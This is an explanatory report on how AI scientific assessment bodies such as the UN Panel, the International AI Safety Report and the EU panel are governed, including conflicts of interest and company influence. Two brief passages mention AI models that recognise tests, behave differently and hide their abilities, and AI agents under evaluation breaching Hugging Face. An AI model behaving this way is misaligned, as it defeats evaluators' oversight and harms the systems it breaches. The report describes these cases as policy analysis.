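# Governing an AI scientific assessment body and the role of companies in its work

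## What an AI assessment body does and which ones exist

An AI assessment body is a group of experts that gathers and judges existing evidence about artificial intelligence for policymakers but makes no rules. Its members read the research on what AI systems can do and their effects, decide how much to trust each finding, and publish an account that governments can share. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988 to do this for climate science. The United Nations has had such a body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), since 2026. The International AI Safety Report is an older series that covers a narrower field. The European Union also has a scientific panel, which serves its regulator.

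All of these bodies face the same difficulty. Frontier companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold much of the data and expertise that an assessment needs, but they also have a stake in its conclusions.

### Assessment and its neighbours

Scientific assessors review findings that others have produced. The IPCC, for example, runs no climate experiments of its own. Suleyman (2023), in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued that a body that stays out of primary research and policy proposals can avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Such a body never has to grade its own results, but its experts can still have conflicts of interest from their employers, shareholdings and earlier papers, and somebody has to choose which studies count.

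Testing means examining a particular system, for instance by giving a model a series of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Government AI safety institutes and some private groups do this. An assessment body reviews their results along with other evidence and judges what conclusions the evidence as a whole supports.

Advisers recommend what a government should do. The UN also had an advisory group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, from 2023 to 2024. The *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) describes it as a temporary, policy-oriented group that advised the Secretary-General, and contrasts it with the UN Panel, a standing mechanism for scientific assessment. Regulators set binding rules and punish breaches, which the UN Panel has no power to do.

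The distinction between assessment and advice is the hardest to maintain. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) calls for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that its findings should bear on decisions governments face without recommending what they should decide.

Outside testing of frontier models is a good example. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observed that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It added that without independent third-party assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A minister could use this finding to argue for mandatory testing, but would still have to weigh the costs and decide.

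Elsewhere in the same document the panel slips into giving mild advice. It calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", describes the existing ones as partial and ad hoc, and concludes that "more sustained processes are needed". The panel, itself a UN body, then suggests a UN-based platform as one promising option.

A report can also take a side without recommending anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's preliminary report describing AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording obscures the people who design and train the systems more than earlier OECD and EU definitions did, and predicts that policymakers who rely on it will overlook those people too. Salvaggio also grants that the report elsewhere blames harm primarily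 on decisions about design and deployment. The objection shows that a rule against making recommendations does not guarantee neutrality, because a definition directs attention to some remedies and away from others.

### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an individual member's judgement, or that a reasonable observer would think could bias it. A professor who consults for a frontier company has a conflict when writing about that company's models, even if the consulting never affects the text.

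Capture is a condition of the whole body, in which its agenda or findings come to serve an interested party instead of the public. This can happen even when no member has a conflict of interest, if the body sees only the evidence that companies release or if its staff learn to avoid subjects that might jeopardize their access. A body with several conflicted members can still avoid capture, provided that their colleagues know about the ties and can overrule them. Capture is harder to detect than a conflict of interest because much of it consists of the body failing to examine certain questions.

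Resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence, and those the Assembly appoints must continue to do so. Indirect funding of a body or its members is harder to classify. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it has assessed.

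A panel described as "independent" may be independent of companies, governments or both, and people often don't say which. Independence from companies means that no company can steer the panel's membership, funding, evidence or wording. Independence from governments means that no state can instruct the members or edit their findings. A body can have a good deal of one and little of the other. The IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research, so companies have little influence over its evidence, but member governments approve its summaries line by line. Members of the UN Panel, by contrast, promise to take no instructions from any government or other source, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings, according to the panel's FAQ. But they depend heavily on companies for evidence about frontier models.

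An assessment body that is completely separate from governments loses the legitimacy that their participation can give it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence, and that institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. Companies can't offer the legitimacy that governments can, and they base their claim to a role on knowing things nobody else does.

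### Why AI is a hard case

Researchers usually have to ask a frontier model's developer how the model behaved in internal tests or what millions of people use it for. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

The concentration of AI development in companies is recent and has grown. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late-2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and 15 from academia. For 2025, the UN Panel's preliminary report put the private sector's share of notable models at 91%. The share of AI PhDs who stayed in academia also fell, from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% by 2022, when more than 70% went to industry, according to the OECD article.

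These figures measure who builds models, which only partly indicates who understands their effects. Schools and hospitals may know more than a developer about how a chatbot has affected their pupils or patients. But companies have a large advantage in safety testing, where the UN Panel found that the firms being evaluated also largely design the methods. An assessment body loses information if it limits companies' involvement, but working closely with them gives them a chance to shape its conclusions.

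Slow assessment makes this problem worse. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate. The IPCC was set up in 1988, but none of its reports found "a discernible human influence on global climate" until 1995. AI leaves less time for assessment than climate change did. The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but the moment to act may have passed by the time the evidence exists.

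Test scores give an idea of how fast AI models are improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A study that takes a year to run, review and publish may therefore describe a model well behind the current ones. An assessment body that is only allowed to synthesise existing research starts with that delay and adds the time its own work takes.

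Tests of AI models also become less reliable over time. The preliminary report notes that models reach nearly perfect scores on more and more tests, that they may have memorised published answers, and that some may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Old results can therefore overstate a model's skill if it had memorised the answers, or understate it if the model hid what it can do.

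AI assessors also cannot rely on forecasts as climate scientists do. The OECD article noted that AI research had no widely accepted method for long-term prediction, and that expert estimates of when AI would reach particular levels of performance differed by decades or even centuries. On some questions, an assessment body may be able to offer only agreement on what is not yet known. That is still useful to a government whose officials are hearing confident predictions from many sources.

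### From a proposal to a UN body

Suleyman and Schmidt published their article in the *Financial Times* on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed one "before we charge head first into over-regulating". They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would regularly evaluate the state of the technology, its risks and its likely timelines. The panel would also give companies a trusted body to report to, even before any law required them to report.

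Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, published a fuller version with seven signatories. That version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), listed the principles such a body should meet. Two of the signatories ran AI companies at the time. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, was chief executive of Inflection AI, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic. A third, Schmidt, had led Google from 2001 to 2011. The other four came from outside the AI industry: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of Carnegie; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Ian Bremmer, founder of a political-risk consultancy; and Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US official.

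The signatories' industry ties do not make the design a bad one. They asked for analysis free of commercial bias and for a stable funding base that would allow "complete analytic independence". But under the heading "Impartial", they also wanted the body to protect corporate intellectual property, so that all major actors would feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. Companies may well need to feel comfortable before they share information voluntarily. But a company might feel most comfortable with an assessor that never challenges it, so comfort is an odd test of impartiality.

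The proposal also gave the panel work beyond assessment. The panel would help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed, and it would advance new international benchmarks. The IPCC model is quite different because the IPCC does no primary research, a restraint Suleyman and Schmidt had praised the week before.

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body finished its work in September 2024 with the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body's first request was for a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Within days, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum for governments and other interested parties. After eleven more months of negotiation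 over the terms, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The 2023 signatories wanted a body that would concentrate on safety and security and leave other issues to other forums. The General Assembly chose a broader scope, asking for assessments of opportunities, risks and impacts across all civilian uses of AI.

### The three bodies

The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, they synthesise and analyse existing research. They must present one summary report a year at the UN's Global Dialogue and may add thematic briefs on subjects they choose. The mandate covers only the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons. The panel interprets this as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. This boundary is awkward because civilians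 and soldiers can use the same models.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. Its acknowledged gaps include AI's effect on employment and whether existing governance instruments work, on which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. A first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It examines a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, according to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may decide later that year whether the panel's terms continue, and would have little more than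 the two reports and some briefs to judge by.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UK government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. The series covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how developers and others might reduce those risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Nominees of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU give the chair technical feedback only, and the report endorses no particular policy. It is more a recurring publication than an institution,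 and no treaty or UN resolution underpins it.

Of the three bodies, the EU scientific panel is the most closely tied to regulation. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for a panel of independent experts to help the European Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The experts advise on how to evaluate these models and which of them carry systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely across the EU's market and society. They can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission decides how to respond, but the panel's judgement can lead it to act against a named company, which gives that company a more immediate reason to contest the judgement than it would have to contest a general survey of the science. Because the panel's work supports enforcement, it writes mainly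 for the Commission, while the other two bodies write for governments in general and the public.

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel. The panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition of the safety report as its source for the evidence dilemma and the remark about developer goodwill. A government that finds the same statement in both documents should not count it as two independent confirmations.

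A 2024 report by Carnegie and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, described in the OECD article, suggested dividing the work more sharply, with the UN building broad consensus at its own slower pace and another organisation assessing extreme risks on shorter timelines. The two bodies' formal roles roughly fit that plan, but the UN Panel devoted its first brief to the loss of human control over AI and published it within months of the incident that prompted it.

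Anyone setting up another such body, or judging one of these, must consider six choices. The first is who controls the body, because whoever does can usually revisit the other five.

1. Who controls the body, its mandate and its agenda?
2. Who sits on it, and what part may company experts play?
3. Which interests must members declare, and what happens once they have?
4. Who pays, and on what conditions?
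5. How does the body obtain evidence that only companies hold?
6. Who drafts, reviews and approves the findings?

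## Choosing who controls the body

Control of an assessment body consists of five powers, and different people can hold each of them:

1. Setting the agenda, which means deciding which questions the body studies and which it leaves alone.
2. Appointing the members.
3. Writing the procedures, such as what counts as evidence and how members settle disagreements.
4. Accepting the final text, and demanding changes before accepting it.
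5. Ending the body, or starving it by withholding money and staff.

A body that lets no outsider edit its reports can look independent but still rely on one government for its staff. Its writers may then soften a finding because they worry about next year's budget, even if the government never asks them to.

The table shows who holds each power under five models, three of which exist. The other two were proposed while the UN was designing its panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested a hybrid of government and expert control. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, suggested a model based on ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. A plenary is a meeting of all member governments,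 and a bureau is the small group that leads the work.

| Model | Agenda | Members | Procedures | Final text | Ending or starving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led (IPCC, IPBES) | Plenary | Governments elect the bureau and nominate authors | Plenary | Plenary approves the summaries | Member governments and donors |
| Expert-run (UN Panel) | Members, within the General Assembly's mandate | Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints | Co-chairs and vice-chairs | Members | Assembly can end it, donors can starve it |
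| Chair-led (International AI Safety Report) | Summit governments set the subject, chair decides the content | UK government picks the chair, governments nominate advisers | Chair and advisers | Chair | UK government, which supplies the staff |
| Hybrid (Oxford proposal) | Expert committee, within four set subjects | Council of 40 states approves a slate of experts | Main voting rules set at the start | Council, by two-thirds | General Assembly, with budget advice from the council |
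| Multistakeholder (CCIA proposal) | Not specified, but existing research only | Steering committee from five sectors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Governments in charge

The IPCC belongs to its 195 member governments. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a guide for designers of a similar body on antimicrobial resistance, describes their role at each stage of a report. Governments decide to have a report written, elect the bureau that will lead it, nominate authors, approve the outline, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line. The bureau picks authors from the nominees, and the authors assess the research and write the chapters.

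IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, works in much the same way. According to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the plenaries of both bodies also set the rules for conflicts of interest, decision-making and preparing reports.

Governments benefit from this work. Officials learn the science by commenting on drafts, and Hughes reports that doing so gives them a sense of ownership. A government that has approved every line of a summary will also find it awkward to disown that summary in negotiations.

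The IPCC's member governments decide by consensus, so the panel has to accommodate every objection that a government holds strongly and voices. A company without a seat can therefore weaken a finding through a single sympathetic delegation. At the 1995 session on the science summary, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to slow the meeting down. The IPCC curtailed outside groups' right to intervene in such sessions, but delegates can still take industry's advice beforehand. With AI, the governments most likely to object would be those with frontier companies of their own.

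Institutions that host the staff also gain some control. The IPCC's central secretariat has about 15 people in Geneva and no direct role in writing the reports. Separate support units of five to ten people do that work for each of the three working groups, and the government of the developed-country co-chair pays for them. Historically, nearly all of these support staff worked at that co-chair's own institution. Hughes found that the institution's scientific outlook and research networks dominated the reports as a result, although no rule gave it that influence.

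### Experts in charge, under a UN mandate

The General Assembly kept the power to appoint the UN Panel's members and to end the panel, but it left most other decisions to the members: they elect their own co-chairs, form their own working groups and choose the subjects of their briefs. Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", but the text does not provide for a vote on the report.

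The resolution also provides no rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to both write and apply the rules. In the IPCC, the plenary writes the rules and the bureau applies them, so a bureau member who wants an exception has to ask the plenary.

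Governments have asked the panel to explain how it works. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, one delegate urged them to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result. Four months later, the EU still had to ask how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice and how it avoided bias when it consulted outside experts informally, according to *EU Statement* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

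The panel had meanwhile been improvising. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the co-chairs' session with the Assembly that June, records Yoshua Bengio explaining how an "agile group" of volunteers handled urgent editorial decisions. Any member could attend its weekly meetings. This is a reasonable way to finish a report in under five months, but the people who make urgent decisions close to a deadline have considerable control over the wording. A permanent body should have a written rule for appointing them.

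States without formal power over the agenda can still try to influence it. At the same session, the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the mandate doesn't allow. The EU suggested nine subjects for briefs. The first brief, published in September, dealt with loss of control. That subject was not on the EU's list, although it overlapped with cybersecurity, which was. So far, the members seem to be choosing the subjects themselves.

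### How the UN arrived at this model

The developing countries did not want the expert-run design. In early 2025 the diplomats leading the talks, from Costa Rica and Spain, circulated a paper on the possible elements of a deal, which proposed independent experts and an open nomination process under a selection committee (UN, 2025). The Group of 77 (2025) rejected the committee on 14 March. It wanted a structure close to the IPCC's, with a plenary of governments, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in the working groups.

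The first full draft followed five days later and was an attempt at a compromise. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to it. Civil-society groups disliked this as well. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* objected to a "government-centric approach" and asked for safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance.

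Governments came closest to getting a plenary in May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also elect half of the 20-person committee that would appoint the panel's members. The next draft, on 4 June, dropped both the plenary and the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the UN General Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights group that had welcomed the appointment committee, called this draft "a clear regression".

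On 17 July the two lead diplomats, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. Bargaining evidently continued, because the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from that draft. The July draft did not mention nominations by member states, but under the adopted resolution the Secretary-General is to give them "due consideration". Governments therefore recovered a little of the power to appoint in the weeks before adoption.

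It is harder to establish who opposed whom. Oweke writes that the developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, plus a larger part in nominating experts, while the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. The drafts are consistent with it, since a plenary was added and then removed, but they don't show who removed it. In March, the Group of 77 had asked for much more than a tenuous link, so either the bloc lowered its demands during the talks or Oweke understates them.

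The role of companies caused far less disagreement. Oweke reports widespread agreement that the panel needed protection from big tech, because industry pays for so much AI research and steers it towards commercial uses. The resolution contains only a few rules that would provide that protection. The final text requires candidates to disclose their interests, which the June draft only encouraged, and it allows at most two members from any one affiliation. But the negotiators did not bar company employees from sitting on the panel, and they invited the private sector to donate.

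### Where to put the secretariat

Governments also wanted the UN itself to provide only administration and logistics because, according to Oweke, its agencies have clashing mandates on AI, compete for a shrinking pot of donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own positions. Oweke adds that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

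The drafts support this account too. The March draft named the digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as the bodies that would provide staff. By June, the draft no longer named any of them. The adopted resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on capacities across the UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI.

The UN's digital technology office, ITU and UNESCO ended up staffing the secretariat anyway. According to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres said in the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* that the same three organisations had reviewed the candidates for the panel. None of this breaks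 the resolution, which required the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources", and these are the parts of the UN that already had people working on AI.

The UN has responded to concerns about this arrangement by saying that the secretariat has an enabling role and "does not direct the Panel's scientific work". That answers a charge of editorial control, but the FAQ also lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among the staff's tasks, which goes further than the logistics governments had in mind. If 40 part-time experts ask the staff to summarise the research on AI and jobs, whoever writes the summary decides which studies the experts see first, although they remain free to read more. The IPCC's support units show how this kind of influence can build up even when nobody is directing the scientific work.

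There is no sign that this has happened at the UN Panel. According to the co-chairs, the members chose the report's structure and wrote the drafts. As an easy precaution, each report could name the staff who worked on it, their home agencies and the sections they helped with.

### A chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report concentrates control in its chair. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for a report and makes the final decisions, which the government nominees who advise the chair cannot overrule. The chair and these advisers agreed the rules for the first report, with a review due before later ones. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the independent experts collectively have full discretion over the content, under the chair's leadership.

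Unlike the UN resolution, the rules provide for dissent. According to the UK government's procedures page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views if differences persist. Recording disagreement matters more when the chair alone can settle every argument, because it lets readers see what the chair decided against.

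A single decision-maker works quickly. The interim report came out six months after the UK commissioned Bengio, and no government had to approve its wording.

The fifth power is the weak point. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and extended Bengio's term as chair for that year. A year later the staff were still inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. That institute also tests frontier models, so the staff work for an organisation whose results the report may have to weigh. The UK government alone could also end the operation by deciding not to commission another edition, without a vote and perhaps without an announcement.

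Governments that don't like the report can also leave. The United States took part in the Bletchley summit but is not on IISD's list of countries that nominated advisers for 2026.

### Two designs the UN did not adopt

Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments some influence over the text without the delays of consensus. They proposed that the General Assembly elect 40 states to an advisory council for three years. The council would approve a slate of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Those experts would write an annual report and oversee four working groups, one each on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

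The council would then vote. Any state on it could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. If all 40 states vote, that means 27, so 14 states could protect a sentence from the rest. This is a big improvement on consensus, under which a single determined government can hold up a line. But the annual report as a whole also needs a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the working groups release their own reports as preliminary drafts without the council's approval, so the public could still see the evidence if a hostile minority delayed the annual report.

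Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group. An industry advisory council and a similar one for civil society would each meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the working draft. The industry council could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous, which should be rare among competing firms. The hope is that regular meetings will lead companies to share more. They may, and early comments can catch factual errors, but companies that see the draft months before the vote also learn which findings to lobby governments about.

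The proposal cites two precedents for its council. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a 36-state council that appoints its expert commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-state board that approves changes to safety standards. Both organisations write standards that governments then apply, so it makes sense for governments to have the final say. But an assessment has to convince people who would discount it if governments had voted on its wording.

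CCIA had a different idea of fairness, that states and non-state groups should take part as equals. It proposed a steering committee with one or two members from each of five sectors: governments, industry, academia, civil society and the technical community. The committee would collect nominations and choose the panel's leaders. The panel would include company representatives because, CCIA argued, so much of the expertise is in the private sector.

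Industry would formally hold a fifth of the committee's seats, but people with industry ties could hold more, since many members of AI's "technical community" work for companies and many academics take company funding. CCIA also wanted experts who could offer "pro-innovation approaches to AI governance", a criterion that would select members partly by their views. In its comments on the March draft, CCIA (2025) asked for clear mechanisms to prevent "undue political interference in any outputs". It did not ask for similar protection against commercial interference, although the draft already required candidates to disclose their interests.

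ICANN is also a poor comparison. Its participants may disagree about almost everything, but they all need a working domain name system. An AI assessment examines one sector's products, and an accurate finding may cost that sector money. The argument about expertise is still a good reason to hear from company scientists, perhaps often, but not to let companies help choose the chair.

### Credibility, legitimacy and speed

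Whoever controls the body can aim for findings that other scientists trust, acceptance by governments, and timely reports. Speed is the easiest of these to compare. Hughes puts the IPCC's cycle at five to eight years, while Oweke puts it at six to seven and IPBES's at about three. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report both have cycles of roughly one year, and the Oxford hybrid would too, with working-group reports in between.

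The IPCC's pace is far too slow for AI. A seven-year cycle that finished at the end of 2026 would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Government approval takes up only part of that time, because an IPCC report also takes hundreds of authors through four meetings and several rounds of review. Oweke credits the long cycles with letting the drafts stand up to scrutiny. The UN Panel's thematic briefs, by contrast, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Removing governments from the process saves time without weakening the science, but a body in a hurry will be tempted to remove reviewers too, which would weaken it.

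Legitimacy is more complicated. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed splitting the work between two bodies, with member states deeply involved in the UN's half. It warned that a purely scientist-led UN panel could dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that the UN can offer. The UN later created a panel much like the one Carnegie had warned about, and its first outputs do not look diluted on risk. But its members were appointed by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The US objection matters more than a single vote normally would because so many of the frontier companies are American.

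A plenary would probably not have brought the United States in. According to the Star Tribune, its delegate said that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A plenary would have given such regimes a direct say over the UN Panel's findings, which they do not have now. The US also stayed out of the 2026 safety report, which has no plenary and no UN mandate. It seems to object to international bodies of this kind in general, so a designer should not give up the experts' control of the text in the hope of winning it over.

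For AI, the best division of powers is probably to let governments propose questions, comment on drafts and attach signed dissents, and to leave the wording to the experts. Governments would then have a reason to read the report but could not delay it. However, they could disown it more easily than they can an IPCC summary.

### The case against having such a body

Some critics oppose having an assessment body at all. After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argued against one in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It objected that the IPCC has been too pessimistic, that its scientists face pressure to conform, that governments stack its author teams with allies, and that a similar body for AI could end up approving models before they reach the market.

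The need for consensus makes the charge of pessimism less convincing, because alarming claims are usually the hardest to get everyone to agree on. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) lists the softening of summaries by governments as one of the IPCC's trade-offs. Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's other co-chair, told the General Assembly that scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A co-chair has an interest in making a report sound urgent, but the mechanism she describes is plausible. The agenda is a more likely source of pessimism. A body that is allowed to study only risks will mostly publish bad news, and this criticism can be made of the International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel has to cover opportunities as well.

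Conformity is a more serious problem. Agreed wording can hide a minority view that turns out to be right, and AI has only a small group of prominent assessors, with Bengio leading two of the three main bodies. Recording dissent would help. If a body published several reports on a subject as disputed as AI and no member ever dissented, that would support CEI's criticism.

Governments may stack the body if they nominate its authors, as they do in the IPCC, although the IPCC's bureau then makes the selection. This risk is a reason to have different groups nominate and select authors, but not much of a reason to do without the body, since governments can just as easily stack their own national advisory committees.

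The fear of pre-market approval has not come true. Neither the UN Panel nor the safety report can approve or block a model. CEI's example of a step towards approval was a testing agreement between governments and eight companies at Bletchley, which needed no assessment body. A panel's findings could make regulation more popular, or less popular if they show that some feared harm is rare.

CEI also doesn't address what governments would do instead. Ministers would still hear about AI from companies, campaigners and their own officials. The United States, China and the UK have the means to check what they hear, but most countries don't, and those countries would lose the most if the critics prevailed.

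### How each model tends to fail

These failures are easier to correct early, while the people responsible can still change the rules without admitting to a scandal.

| Model | Typical failure | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led | Governments delay or weaken findings that would hurt their own industries | Approval sessions overrun, summaries become vaguer than the chapters, delegates use a company's wording |
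| Expert-run | An inner group makes up the rules as it goes, or governments lose interest | Procedures stay unpublished, wording changes in small late meetings, few states attend briefings |
| Chair-led | The report depends on one person and one host | No plan for a successor, yearly extensions, countries stop nominating advisers |
| Hybrid | The council and the experts fight over the text | States vote in blocs, footnotes pile up on one subject, the report misses its date |
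| Multistakeholder | The sector with the most money and staff takes over | Company employees fill other sectors' seats, civil-society seats stay empty, every risk comes with a matching benefit |

Some of these signs are already visible. The safety report has had a temporary host since it began, and it has lost the support of the United States. The Assembly was responsible for the UN Panel starting work without written procedures, but the panel can fix this by publishing procedures.

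The members can do much less about the Assembly's power to end the panel or leave it short of money. At the June briefing, Bengio had to ask the delegates to keep funding in-person meetings, after members had settled much of the report's structure at a single retreat in Madrid. The UN has given better protection to its committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. That committee draws on the UN's regular budget and reports directly to the General Assembly. Velasco and colleagues credit it with long-term stability but say it can be slow to respond to new issues. An AI panel with the same security would need a fixed publication date to keep it from slowing down too.

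## Selecting members and defining the role of company experts

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce to the UN Panel. That June the European Commission appointed 60 people to the EU scientific panel under a rule that would have disqualified all four employees. Both institutions describe their experts as independent, so they evidently disagree about whether an employee of a company that builds AI can be independent.

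### How the UN chose its 40 members

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had to fill in a form and send a CV of no more than three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a seat.

The work is unpaid, which favours people whose employers let them do it during working hours. A university or a large technology company can afford to lend the panel a scientist for three years, but a small charity may not be able to, and a self-employed researcher loses income. The EU, by contrast, pays its experts for tasks requested by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

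The published criteria for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates whom governments had nominated. Neither the Panel's call nor its FAQ weights these criteria, so unsuccessful candidates cannot know which one counted. With 65 applicants for each seat, expertise alone probably left a long shortlist, and the balancing criteria must have decided much of the remaining selection.

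The rules also barred UN employees from applying and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The nationality limit and the ban on UN staff came late in the negotiations, in the draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments made no similar rule against employees of AI companies.

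Guterres published a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions, so 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The delegate said that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The delegate did not describe any member as unsuitable. Paraguay also voted against, but the UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for its vote.

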